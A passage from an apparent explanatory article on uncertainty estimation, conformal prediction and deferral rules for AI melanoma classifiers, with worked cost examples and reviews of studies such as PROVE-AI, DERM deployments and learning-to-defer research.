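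Melanoma is so rare that every case could fall into the uncovered part. If the invented clinic uses its 1,000 lesions to set q for 95% coverage, q is the value of s at position 951, which is 0.1, so a diagnosis needs a score of at least 90% to be included. The clinic could instead calculate q separately for each diagnosis, using only the lesions that turned out to have it. The last column of the table shows the results of this method with a coverage target of 90% for both melanomas and other lesions.

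| Melanoma score | Lesions | Melanomas | Set with a single q | Set with a separate q for each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | empty | melanoma |
| 10% | 80 | 8 | other | melanoma |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | other | melanoma, other |
| 0.125% | 800 | 1 | other | other |

With a single q, the sets contain the correct diagnosis for 970 of the 1,000 lesions, well above the target. But none of the 20 melanomas has melanoma in its set, even though the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

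The class-specific version includes melanoma in a lesion's set whenever the melanoma score is at least 1%. This puts melanoma in the sets of 19 of the 20 melanomas, but also in the sets of 898 of the 980 other lesions (92%). A set that contains only "melanoma" is easy to misread as a firm diagnosis, but only 18 of the 100 lesions with that set are melanomas. The guarantee applies to how often melanomas have melanoma in their sets, not to how often lesions with melanoma in their sets are melanomas.

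In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained five networks on HAM10000 and set the cutoff with 500 of its images. Overall coverage on the test images met the target, but coverage was too high for nevi and too low for all six other diagnoses, including melanoma.

Mehrtens and colleagues also question how useful the sets are when there are few diagnoses. With only "benign" and "malignant", a non-empty set contains either one diagnosis or both, and a set with both gives a doctor no information. A method could reach 90% coverage by giving both diagnoses for 90% of lesions and a single wrong one for the rest. When they reduced the seven HAM10000 diagnoses to benign and malignant, most sets contained both at high coverage targets. They also warn against the common practice of trusting a diagnosis because it is alone in its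 set. Such diagnoses are often more accurate, but conformal prediction doesn't guarantee this.

### When the prevalence changes

The reasoning about ten equally likely places fails if the new lesion comes from a different source than the others, even if only the prevalence of melanoma differs. Suppose a method covers 99% of other lesions and 60% of melanomas. Where melanomas make up 10% of lesions, total coverage is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60%, or 95%. At the eight German hospitals in the ADAE study, 39% of the lesions were melanomas. At that prevalence, coverage would be 84%, even with the same classifier, the same cameras and no change in how each disease looks. At a prevalence of 2%, coverage would be 98%, and the clinic might conclude that the method works especially well there.

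Mehrtens and colleagues showed this with microscope images of lymph nodes, some of which contained tumour. Coverage met the target on ordinary test images, but not when they resampled those images to change how often tumour occurred. It also missed the target on images from two hospitals that had supplied no images for training or for setting the cutoff. The section on referral describes a smartphone study that measured coverage, and the detection of unfamiliar diseases, after a move to a new setting.

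The class-specific version's guarantees still hold when only the prevalence of melanoma changes, because the guarantees for melanomas and for other lesions each depend only on how the lesions in that class look. A new camera or a different mix of benign lesions can still break them.

A weighted version handles some of those changes by weighting each lesion used to set q according to how much more common such images are at the new site than at the old one. Suppose the last three of the nine lesions above, with s values of 0.40, 0.65 and 0.90, have no pigment, and such lesions are three times as common at the new clinic relative to pigmented ones. Each of those three then counts three times, and each of the other six counts once. If the new lesion is pigmented, it also counts once, for a total of 16. The clinic adds up the weights in increasing order of s until the sum reaches at least 80%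 of 16, or 12.8. The sum is 12 at an s of 0.65 and 15 at 0.90, so q rises from 0.65 to 0.90 and the sets grow to allow for the harder lesions.

The weights must be accurate, and estimating them for whole photographs is much harder than counting unpigmented lesions. Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size, so the nine lesions in the example are worth only about seven equally weighted ones. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that this version assumes covariate shift, in which the mix of images changes but a given image has the same probability of melanoma at both sites. A change in prevalence alone breaks this assumption, because the same photograph can carry a 30% risk at a referral hospital and a 4.4% risk at an ordinary clinic. In that case the lesions need weights based on their diagnoses, so that melanomas count as much in setting q as they do among the new clinic's patients.

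The most reliable remedy is to recalculate q using diagnosed lesions from the new site. Mehrtens and colleagues did this with 1,000 images from the two new hospitals, and coverage returned to the target. At a clinic where 2% of lesions are melanomas, however, 1,000 lesions include only about 20 melanomas. If the clinic uses the class-specific version with a target of 90%, its actual coverage for melanomas could be from about 75% to 99%.

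## Deciding which lesions to refer to a dermatologist

A clinic can take a biopsy, release the patient (send them home without further examination), or have a dermatologist examine the lesion before deciding between the two. Whether the referral is worthwhile depends on the probability of melanoma, the cost of the appointment and how often the dermatologist is right.

### Release, refer or biopsy

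Let C_R be the cost of a referral, including the dermatologist's time and the patient's wait. As before, C_FN is the cost of a missed melanoma and C_FP the cost of a needless biopsy. Suppose for now that the dermatologist always makes the right decision. For a lesion with probability p of being melanoma, the expected costs are:

| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Release | p × C_FN |
| Refer | C_R |
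| Biopsy | (1 − p) × C_FP |

Releasing the lesion has a lower expected loss than referring it when p is below C_R / C_FN, and so does a biopsy when p is above 1 − C_R / C_FP. The clinic should refer the lesion when p is between these limits.

If the penalties are 19 for a missed melanoma, 1 for a needless biopsy and 0.2 for a referral, the clinic refers lesions whose probability of melanoma is between 0.2 / 19, or about 1%, and 1 − 0.2, or 80%. A higher penalty for referral narrows this range. At 0.95, both limits are 5%, and the clinic chooses only between biopsy and no biopsy.

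Under the rule, the invented clinic with 1,000 lesions refers the 100 scored 50% or 10% and releases the other 900. The referrals cost 20 and the two missed melanomas cost 38. The total of 58 is less than half the cost of biopsying every lesion scored above 5%, which is 120.

Suppose the dermatologist has time for only 80 of the 100 lesions. The clinic should refer the 80 lesions scored 10% and biopsy the 20 scored 50%. Biopsy has an expected loss of 0.9 for a lesion scored 10%, and referral reduces this by 0.7. For a lesion scored 50%, the reduction is only 0.3. The reduction is largest at 5%, where release and biopsy have the same expected loss, but entropy is highest at 50%. A clinic that refers the lesions with the highest entropy first will therefore use appointments on lesions for which referral reduces the expected loss less.

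Real dermatologists make mistakes. If they have sensitivity s and specificity t, the expected cost of a referral becomes

C_R + p × (1 − s) × C_FN + (1 − p) × (1 − t) × C_FP

and the limits move:

| Dermatologist | Release below | Biopsy above | Total cost at the invented clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.05% | 80% | 58 |
| 95% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 1.7% | 38% | 79 |
| 78.6% sensitivity, 75.3% specificity | 2.9% | 11.5% | 114 |

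The last row uses the averages for dermatologists from the meta-analysis by Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues. With those averages, referral brings the total only slightly below the 120 for the simple biopsy rule, because the dermatologist misses about a fifth of the melanomas that an immediate biopsy would have caught. If the clinic kept the limits of 1% and 80% with such a dermatologist, its total would rise to 151, so it would do better without referrals.

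The averages come from lesions that already looked suspicious, and the calculation assumes that the dermatologist is equally accurate at every score and doesn't see the score. A clinic should therefore estimate s and t from its own records before it sets the limits.

### When a score of 1% means a risk of 3%

The lower limit is the more dangerous one to get wrong, because nobody examines the lesions below it again. The invented clinic releases its 100 lesions scored 1% because it expects to miss one melanoma, at a cost of 19, while referring them all would cost 20. If 3% of such lesions are melanomas at a new site, the clinic misses three, at a cost of 57.

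This error adds only 0.002 to the ECE. If the predicted odds of melanoma are too low by the same factor for every lesion, the clinic should have set its release limit at a score of about 0.35% instead of 1%. A change in prevalence can cause this kind of error. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of brain scans, notes that deferral methods usually rely on data similar to what they will encounter in use.

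A hospital can't quickly detect that a score of 1% is too low. If the real risk is 3% and the hospital follows up 100 lesions, there is still a 19% chance that it finds no more than the one melanoma it would expect at a risk of 1%. To show that the risk in a group of lesions is below the release limit of 1.05%, the hospital would need to follow up about 360 of them without finding a melanoma. The clinic's 800 lowest-scoring lesions pass a similar check, because the interval for their risk ends at 0.7%. The 100 lesions scored 1% don't pass, so referring them is safer until the clinic has more data.

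### Error against retained share

Developers usually describe a deferral rule with a curve. They sort the test lesions by the classifier's confidence and withhold the least confident answers, a few at a time. After each step they plot the error rate among the remaining lesions against the retained share, the share of lesions on which the classifier's answer is kept. If the N lesions are in order of falling confidence and the clinic retains the first m of them,

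retained share = m / N

error = (wrong answers among the first m) / m

With a useful confidence measure, the error rate on the retained lesions falls as more lesions are deferred. When Koole and colleagues deferred a fifth of the lesions, it fell from 7.4% to 2.5%, though some confidently wrong answers remained. If confidence were unrelated to errors, the error rate would stay the same apart from chance variation.

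The curve can look excellent while the classifier misses every melanoma it keeps. Suppose the invented clinic's classifier calls a lesion melanoma at a score of 50% or more, and the clinic defers the scores closest to 50% first:

| Lesions deferred | Retained share | Error among retained lesions | Melanomas among retained lesions | Melanomas missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.0% | 20 | 10 |
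| 20 | 98% | 1.0% | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.2% | 2 | 2 |
| 200 | 80% | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |

When the rule defers 100 lesions, accuracy among the released lesions is 99.8% and sensitivity is zero. Like accuracy, this sensitivity gives an incomplete picture, because it leaves out the 18 of 20 melanomas that the rule sent to a dermatologist. A hospital should count the melanomas the rule releases, both as a share of all melanomas (here 2 in 20) and as a share of all released lesions (2 in 900). It can compare the second figure with the release limit.

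The same problem appears in real data. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* describes a test on images of the digestive tract that differed in resolution from the training images. Keeping only the most confident quarter of the answers raised accuracy from 68% to 85%. Specificity rose to 98.5%, but sensitivity rose only from 46% to 61%, so the system still missed 39% of the abnormal images in that quarter. When the images were instead split at random into training and test sets, the most confident quarter contained no errors.

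Developers can also train a network to abstain. Young and colleagues trained their melanoma classifier with a loss that lets the network "bet" on a diagnosis or decline to answer. This method identified reliable answers no better than ordinary training did.

### From dermoscopy to smartphones

Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, tested a complete deferral system on images very different from those it was built on. They used 11,259 images from HAM10000 and Derm7pt, covering melanoma, nevus, benign keratosis and basal cell carcinoma. The network also received each patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. The team set aside images, separate from those used for training and testing, to choose the best version of the network, correct its probabilities and set the deferral thresholds.

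They then froze the system and ran it on 1,376 smartphone photographs from PAD-UFES-20, the Brazilian collection. They did all this five times with different random splits and starting weights, and the figures below are averages.

| Measure | Test images from HAM10000 and Derm7pt | Smartphone images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.3% | 66.0% |
| AUROC, averaged over the diagnoses | 0.926 | 0.880 |
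| Melanoma sensitivity | 66.7% | 41.2% |
| Melanoma AUROC | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| ECE before correction | 6.1% | 21.1% |
| ECE after correction | 3.4% | 11.6% |
| Conformal coverage, with a target of 90% | 90.4% | 84.2% |
| Sets with a single diagnosis | 51.0% | 26.4% |

The network ranked melanomas above other lesions about as well as before, but it recognised far fewer of them and classified 43% of the melanomas as nevi. The measured sensitivity was 41%, but the smartphone set includes only 52 melanomas, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 54%.

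To correct the probabilities, Shakir and colleagues used temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each diagnosis, fitted without any smartphone images. This nearly halved the ECE on the smartphone images but left it more than three times as high as on the familiar collections. The Brier score improved only from 0.546 to 0.542.

The system also returned conformal sets with a separate cutoff for each diagnosis. Their coverage fell to 84.2%, even though the average set grew from 1.56 diagnoses to 1.89. Coverage varied by about five percentage points between runs. Such sets should keep their coverage if only the prevalence of the diagnoses changes, so the fall suggests that the images within some diagnoses also looked different.

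The deferral rule combined four warning signs into one risk score: low confidence, high entropy, a large conformal set and a measure called energy. Energy comes from the network's raw outputs, so it can reflect their overall size, which the softmax discards. The system kept its answer for lesions with low risk scores, marked the middle group for specialist review and deferred the rest. In practice, a specialist would have to see both of those groups. Shakir and colleagues set the threshold to keep about 35% of lesions from the familiar collections, and compared the rule with simpler ones:

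| Rule | Retained share, familiar collections | Accuracy among retained | Retained share, smartphone images | Accuracy among retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 32.4% | 97.9% | 11.5% | 93.0% |
| Confidence only | 35.1% | 98.1% | 7.4% | 85.7% |
| Entropy only | 35.2% | 97.9% | 7.3% | 86.9% |
| Sets with a single diagnosis | 51.0% | 89.9% | 26.4% | 65.2% |

On the unfamiliar images, the combined rule kept far fewer answers, which limited the increase in errors. But a clinic that had planned for 676 referrals per 1,000 lesions would have had to arrange 885. Under the confidence-only rule, the error rate among retained lesions rose from about 2% to 14%. On the smartphone images, keeping only the answers whose conformal set contained one diagnosis gave about the same accuracy as deferring nothing.

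The combined score had no advantage on the familiar collections, so a developer who tested only on those would have had no reason to prefer it. On the smartphone images, a stricter threshold for the combined score retained 7.6% of lesions with 93.8% accuracy. The confidence-only rule retained almost the same share, which makes this comparison fairer, but the difference between the two rules is only about eight photographs per run. With the loosest threshold Shakir and colleagues tried, the combined rule retained 34.3% of the smartphone images, close to its original target, and accuracy fell to 87.3%.

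The accuracy figures don't show how many melanomas the rule would have released. It kept about 158 smartphone images per run and was wrong on 11 of them. Anywhere from none to all of those errors could be missed melanomas, and 11 would be about a fifth of the 52 in the collection.

A hospital shouldn't treat these numbers as a forecast for its own dermoscopy clinic. Switching from dermoscopy to smartphone photographs is a much larger change than moving between two hospitals that both use dermatoscopes, even though Derm7pt also contains some ordinary photographs. The mix of diagnoses changed too. Basal cell carcinomas rose from 5% of the development images to 61% of the smartphone images, while melanomas fell from 14% to 4% and nevi from 70% to 18%.

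To see how much the mix of diagnoses mattered, Shakir and colleagues drew 52 images of each diagnosis from each test set, 10,000 times. The F1 score, averaged over the diagnoses, was 19.4 points lower on the smartphone images in the full sets and 14.8 points lower with equal numbers of each diagnosis, so the change in mix explains roughly a quarter of the loss. The rest could come from the cameras, the patients or the way doctors chose and labelled the lesions. This reanalysis covers only the diagnoses, so it can't show how much of the fall in retained share came from the change in mix.

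The system was also poor at detecting diseases outside its four training categories. Shakir and colleagues gave one of the five trained networks 362 images of such diseases from Diverse Dermatology Images. Confidence separated these out-of-distribution images from in-distribution ones with an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. Entropy reached 0.52 and energy 0.60. A threshold that caught 95% of the out-of-distribution images would also have flagged 97% of the in-distribution ones. The test should have been fairly easy, because the out-of-distribution images were clinical photographs and most of the others were dermoscopic. A clinic therefore can't rely on such a score to keep rashes and rare tumours away from the classifier, and the person taking the photograph has to screen them out.

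### Learning to defer

Dermatologists find some lesions harder than others, but the cost rule above assumes that they are equally accurate on every lesion. The classifier may do better than dermatologists on the lesions they find harder. At the German hospitals, ADAE recognised more melanomas than the dermatologists did among the lesions the dermatologists were unsure about. A rule that uses only the classifier's confidence can't take this into account.

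Suppose two lesions both have a 10% probability of melanoma. For lesions like the first, the dermatologist has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, so the expected loss is 0.39 for a referral and 0.90 for a biopsy. For lesions like the second, sensitivity is 50% and specificity is 80%, which raises the expected loss of a referral to 1.33. The clinic should therefore refer the first lesion and biopsy the second, even though both have the same probability of melanoma.

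Learning to defer is a way of training a system to make this distinction. It requires images with both a confirmed diagnosis and the diagnosis a clinician gave. From these, the system learns to predict which images the clinician gets right. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, trace the general idea of letting a classifier decline to answer back to work on character recognition in 1957. Learning to defer adds the clinician's likely errors. If all mistakes count equally, the ideal rule is to defer when

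P(the clinician is right | image) ≥ P(the most likely diagnosis is right | image)

The system defers to the clinician if the classifier gives its answer a probability of 85% and the clinician is right on 95% of similar images. It keeps the classifier's answer if those figures are 60% and 50%. For melanoma, the system would have to compare expected losses instead of error rates.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train one network for both tasks. They add an output for "defer" to the outputs for the diagnoses and pass all of them through the softmax. For each training image, the loss is

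−log(score for the correct diagnosis) − c × log(score for "defer")

where c is 1 if the clinician was right and 0 otherwise. Reducing the loss raises the "defer" score on the kinds of images that the clinician diagnoses correctly. When the network is in use, it defers if "defer" has the highest score.

With enough data, this leads to the ideal rule, but Verma and Nalisnick found that the estimated probability that the clinician is right can exceed 100%. This estimate is d / (1 − d), where d is the score for "defer", so a d of 0.4 gives 67% but a d of 0.6 gives 150%. In a simulation with everyday photographs, 39% of the test images had estimates above 100%. They replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each diagnosis and for deferral, which keeps every estimate between 0 and 100%. In the same simulation, the ECE of these estimates fell from 7.6% (with impossible values capped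 at 100%) to 3.0%.

They also tested both versions on HAM10000, using a second neural network in place of a dermatologist. This network received patient data as well as the image and was right 74% of the time. The new version predicted the network's errors more accurately than the other, and the combined system's diagnoses were about as accurate as those of competing methods.

*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) extended the method to between two and ten experts, again simulated. As increasingly accurate experts were added on HAM10000, the softmax version sometimes did worse than the classifier alone despite the better experts, whereas the version with separate outputs never did worse than the classifier.

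Simulated experts may make deferral look more useful than it is. Deferring a lesion helps only if the dermatologist can diagnose it correctly, and Cino and colleagues found that the images every network misclassifies are often hard for dermatologists too.

No published study appears to have tested learning to defer with real dermatologists. The closest evidence comes from chest X-rays. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used 324 X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read with and without help from AI. They describe their study as the first test of the method on medical images with real human readings. The AI was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists 91.9%. Standard learning to defer, which chooses between them, also reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone.

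Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the system had a third option, a radiologist who could see the AI's answer. The system then sent 38% of cases to a radiologist, either with or without the AI's answer. But a version that received only the name of the finding, such as fluid around the lungs, did just as well. That version can only learn which of the three options is best for each of 14 findings, so a melanoma classifier that answers a single question would gain nothing from choosing this way. Sun and colleagues also merged the readings of different radiologists into one average reader, so the study can't show whether the system could learn one person's weaknesses.

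Learning to defer has an extra problem at a new hospital, because the dermatologists change along with the patients and cameras. A system that has learned where one team makes mistakes may refer the wrong lesions to another. The new hospital would have to collect its own dermatologists' diagnoses alongside confirmed ones, including enough melanomas to estimate how often those dermatologists miss one.

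### Deferral in real clinics

No prospective trial appears to have used an uncertainty-based deferral rule to decide which patients with skin lesions see a dermatologist. *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, for example, uses uncertainty estimates to recommend biopsies, but tests this approach only on the ISIC and HAM10000 archives.

British hospitals already use a simpler rule with DERM, a classifier made by Skin Analytics. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, written entirely by people affiliated with the company, explains that lesions DERM classifies as malignant or premalignant go to a dermatologist for urgent review, and patients whose lesions it classifies as benign can go home. The decision depends on the suspected diagnosis, not on the classifier's uncertainty.

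An evaluation by NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded research collaboration in south-east England, suggests how often such a rule might release a patient with cancer. Dermatologists reviewed the cases that DERM had classed as low risk and overturned 754 potential discharges, or 36%. Hospital dermatologists later discharged 307 of these patients anyway. The review found seven cancers, most of them low-risk basal cell carcinomas. With about 2,100 potential discharges, DERM alone would have sent home roughly one patient in 300 with a cancer that the review caught. That is below the 1% release limit, even if each of these cancers counts as much as a melanoma. There was no sign that the reviewers had wrongly discharged anyone, but the evaluation covered only patients who returned within six months, and a slow-growing melanoma could take longer to cause concern.

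Results after DERM's introduction at two hospital trusts also look reassuring for melanoma. According to *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, an older version recognised 165 of 173 melanomas and a newer one recognised all 76. The newer version's true sensitivity could still be 95%, about the same as the older version's, but its specificity for skin cancer was much higher, at 70% to 73% compared with 41% to 49%. The trusts had final diagnoses for only 94 lesions on the two darkest skin types, and none was a melanoma, so the results can't show whether releasing patients with these skin types is safe.

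Other prospective studies have included a third option without testing deferral. In *Comparison of humans versus mobile phone powered artificial intelligence for the diagnosis*, the choices were to dismiss a lesion, biopsy it or check it again after three months. The researchers analysed the results twice, first counting monitoring as dismissal, then counting it as a biopsy if the lesion was malignant. Neither analysis gives monitoring its own penalty, as the three-way rule would. Only 18 of the 5,696 lesions were malignant, so each missed cancer lowers the sensitivity by almost six percentage points.

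The Australian SMARTI trial used a classifier that could label a lesion "uncertain", but doctors examined the patients themselves. An "uncertain" result could lead to more biopsies instead of a second examination. The limbic, a medical news site, describes a case in which the AI's label made the patient prefer a biopsy. The investigators recommended further study of the tool to supplement a doctor's examination, not replace it.

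## Showing the score to dermatologists

A clinic that refers a lesion must decide whether to show the dermatologist the classifier's score. The score can draw attention to a melanoma that looks harmless. But the dermatologist can follow a wrong score, ignore a correct one or misunderstand what the number means.

### How a score can mislead

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A dermatologist who would have put a mole's risk at 5% may settle on 30% after seeing a score of 80%. A dermatologist who over-relies on the score goes further and accepts a wrong answer they would have rejected on their own.

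*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The effect could be smaller in practice because the experimenters chose the errors and made them frequent. In dermatology, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues also found that faulty AI misled clinicians at every level, including experts (*Human-computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, 2020).

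Other experiments show the opposite problem, with dermatologists making too little use of correct advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 lesions on a scale from benign to malignant. The dermatologists then saw a simulated AI rating, which was correct for 19 of the 24, and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose only from 63.9% to 64.9%, although copying the AI every time would have given 79%. They corrected a wrong answer after correct advice in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%), and kept a correct answer despite wrong advice in 487 of 569 (86%). The 10% may understate the AI's influence, because Küper and colleagues counted any rating near the middle of the scale as wrong, even if the dermatologist had moved a long way towards the correct advice.

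Showing only a diagnosis can also hide how likely it is. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* followed the first 1,230 lesions that specialist clinics saw after an AI assessment. The AI's diagnosis matched the pathologist's in only 28.6% of cases. This is likely partly because the system favours sensitivity, so it may display "melanoma" for a lesion with a 5% chance of being one. That label is reasonable if the threshold for biopsy is 5%, but a dermatologist who reads it as the most likely diagnosis will greatly overestimate the risk.

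### PROVE-AI

In PROVE-AI, Marchetti and colleagues showed ADAE's scores to 11 dermatologists at one New York cancer centre as they treated their own patients. The 603 lesions came from 435 patients and had already been chosen for biopsy. Of the 95 melanomas, 49 were in situ and 46 were invasive, with a median thickness of 0.56 mm.

At the threshold set in advance for 95% sensitivity, ADAE flagged 92 of the 95 melanomas (96.8%, with a 95% interval of 91.1% to 98.9%). It cleared only 190 of the 508 other lesions, a specificity of 37.4% (33.3% to 41.7%). Among the patients of the five main dermatologists, specificity ranged from 0% to 45%:

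| Dermatologist | Lesions | Melanomas | Lesions biopsied per melanoma | ADAE's sensitivity | ADAE's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 389 | 23 | 16.9 | 100% | 45% |
| 2 | 91 | 26 | 3.5 | 89% | 23% |
| 3 | 56 | 29 | 1.9 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 28 | 0 | – | – | 21% |
| 5 | 22 | 11 | 2.0 | 100% | 9% |
| Six others | 17 | 6 | 2.8 | 100% | 27% |

ADAE cleared the most lesions for dermatologist 1, who biopsied 17 lesions for every melanoma. Dermatologist 3 biopsied fewer than two per melanoma, and ADAE flagged all 27 of that dermatologist's lesions that weren't melanoma. Chance can't explain this, because clearing 0 of 27 is compatible with a true specificity of at most about 12%. A dermatologist this selective learns nothing from ADAE's threshold, since every lesion is above it.

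Specificity also varied with sun damage, age and the site of the lesion. It was 60% for lesions on skin without sun damage and 33% for those on sun-damaged skin. It was 46% in patients under 65 and 24% in older patients, and only 17% for lesions on the head and neck. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that ADAE would be most useful for possible nevi on the trunk or limbs of younger patients.

### How ADAE's scores changed estimates and decisions

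Before seeing ADAE's score, the dermatologist estimated the probability of melanoma. Afterwards, they gave a new estimate and said what they would do if they could change the plan. All the lesions had a biopsy anyway, so these decisions had no consequences.

The dermatologists ranked the lesions better after seeing ADAE's scores. Their AUROC rose from 0.780 to 0.816 (p = 0.042), still below ADAE's own 0.857. The improvement remained when Marchetti and colleagues left out dermatologist 1, who had contributed most of the lesions. But the dermatologists' average estimate of the probability of melanoma, already too high at 20%, rose to 24%, although only 95 of the 603 lesions (16%) were melanomas.

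The display may have contributed to this. It showed ADAE's score as a vertical line among red dots for melanomas and blue dots for benign lesions from the 2020 ISIC challenge. The 95% sensitivity threshold was in the middle, so dermatologists could easily take a line to the right of it to mean that melanoma was more likely than not. Only 92 of the 410 lesions on that side (22%) were melanomas, compared with 3 of 193 (1.6%) on the left. Marchetti and colleagues offer a different explanation, that dermatologists rarely estimate probabilities and vary in how much they trust AI.

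After seeing the scores, the dermatologists would have skipped 175 biopsies, 4 of them on the 95 melanomas and 171 on the 508 other lesions, nearly all benign. All four melanomas were invasive and came from dermatologist 2's patients. Two would have had only routine follow-up, one short-term monitoring, and one an adhesive patch test, which analyses cells lifted from the skin.

ADAE had flagged three of these four melanomas, so over-reliance can't explain most of the misses. The dermatologists disagreed with ADAE's threshold on 66 lesions:

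| | Lesions | Melanomas | Other lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAE flagged, dermatologist would skip the biopsy | 24 | 3 | 21 |
| ADAE cleared, dermatologist would still biopsy | 42 | 2 | 40 |

Following the threshold exactly would have missed three melanomas instead of four and spared 190 other lesions instead of 171. With only five melanomas among the disagreements, the difference is too small to show that dermatologists should always follow ADAE.

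The study also doesn't show how many biopsies ADAE would prevent. No comparison group reconsidered its decisions without a score, and a second look alone might have persuaded dermatologists to skip some biopsies. Dermatologist 1 accounted for 141 of the 171 lesions that were spared a biopsy, while dermatologists 3 and 5 would still have biopsied every lesion. A clinic whose dermatologists are already selective should expect a much smaller reduction.

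### Net benefit

Whether sparing 171 needless biopsies is worth missing four melanomas depends on how heavily a missed melanoma counts. Net benefit combines the two on one scale:

net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × p* / (1 − p*)

TP is the number of melanomas biopsied, FP is the number of other lesions biopsied, N is the total number of lesions, and p* is the biopsy threshold. At a threshold of 5%, the last factor is 1/19, so 19 needless biopsies cancel out one melanoma found, the same weighting as in the biopsy rule.

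Biopsying all 603 lesions has a net benefit of (95 − 508/19) / 603, or 0.113. The dermatologists' decisions after seeing ADAE's scores have a net benefit of (91 − 337/19) / 603, or 0.121. Those decisions avoid 171 biopsies of lesions that aren't melanoma, which count as much as finding 171 / 19 = 9 melanomas, but they miss four melanomas, so the net gain is five. That is equivalent to avoiding 95 needless biopsies without missing any melanoma, or about 16 per 100 lesions. Marchetti and colleagues report 15 to 20 per 100, after leaving out 22 other skin cancers because biopsying those isn't needless in the same sense.

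The gain changes with the threshold:

| Biopsy threshold | Needless biopsies that count as much as one missed melanoma | Gain from the dermatologists' decisions, in melanomas | Gain from following ADAE's threshold exactly, in melanomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 19 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 9 | 15.0 | 18.1 |
| 20% | 4 | 38.8 | 44.5 |

Both columns compare the decisions with biopsying every lesion. The dermatologists' decisions are better than that only if one missed melanoma counts as no more than 171 / 4, or about 43, needless biopsies. Marchetti and colleagues put this limit at about 50.

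These gains depend on only four missed melanomas out of 95, which is compatible with a true miss rate of about 2% to 10%. At 10%, the dermatologists would miss nine or ten melanomas, and the gain at a 5% threshold would disappear. The calculation also counts all four as missed, although monitoring or the patch test might have caught two of them later.

### Training with rewards for clinical harm

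ADAE's developers trained it to recognise melanoma and left whoever sets the threshold to weigh the harms of errors. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) included those harms in training. They started with an ordinary network trained on HAM10000 to recognise seven diagnoses. Three dermatologists then wrote a table of rewards for correct answers and penalties for mistakes, with values that depended on the disease. A second, smaller network took the first network's features and probabilities as input, learned to predict the reward for each possible answer, and chose the answer with the highest predicted reward.

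Suppose a lesion has a 30% probability of melanoma and a 70% probability of nevus. The reward is 5 points for a correct melanoma diagnosis, −5 for a missed melanoma, 1 for a correct nevus diagnosis and −1 for a false alarm. The expected reward is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 for answering "melanoma" and −0.8 for answering "nevus". The network should therefore answer "melanoma", even though nevus is more likely.

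On 1,511 test images, the reward-trained network recognised 79.5% of melanomas, compared with 61.4% for the ordinary one. Accuracy averaged over the seven diagnoses was about the same, but the total number of wrong diagnoses rose from 298 to 333. Barata and colleagues also report less overconfidence, citing a rise in median entropy on wrong answers from 1.13 to 1.81 bits. However, median entropy over all answers rose even more, from 0.30 to 1.46 bits. The network became less confident in general, so its confidence may not separate right answers from wrong ones any better than before.

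For the reader study, 89 dermatologists diagnosed images in batches of ten, first alone and then with the percentages from one of the two networks:

| | Without AI | With the ordinary network | With the reward-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
| Melanoma sensitivity | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Best management, all lesions | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| Best management, melanomas | 70.1% | 73.4% | 86.4% |

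These improvements are much larger than those in the study by Küper and colleagues, but the conditions were favourable. Two of every ten images showed melanoma, and 79% of the test images came from Austria and Australia, the two countries that had supplied the training images.

A simple threshold might have helped as much. When Barata and colleagues applied ten experts' thresholds to the ordinary network's probabilities, 85.4% of melanomas were selected for removal, against 82.5% with the reward-trained network, a difference that could be due to chance. With local treatment as a third option, thresholds mismanaged 5.2% of malignant and premalignant lesions, and reward training mismanaged 13.4%. Reward training did better for patients with many moles, where the network could use data from all of a patient's lesions together. It selected 34 of 55 early melanomas for removal and 11 for monitoring,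 while the experts' median thresholds selected 14 for removal. But it also selected 42% of the benign lesions for monitoring.

The dermatologists never saw the ordinary network's output with a threshold applied, so the reader study can't show whether the network's special training was necessary. A hospital can also change a threshold without retraining the network. Percentages derived from rewards combine the likelihood of melanoma with the harm of missing it. A dermatologist who compares them with a 5% biopsy threshold counts that harm twice, because the threshold already reflects it.

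### Showing uncertainty

No published experiment appears to have tested whether dermatologists make better decisions when they see a calibrated uncertainty beside each diagnosis. Küper and colleagues showed dermatologists a percentage but varied it at random within a narrow range, so they couldn't have used it to tell right answers from wrong ones.

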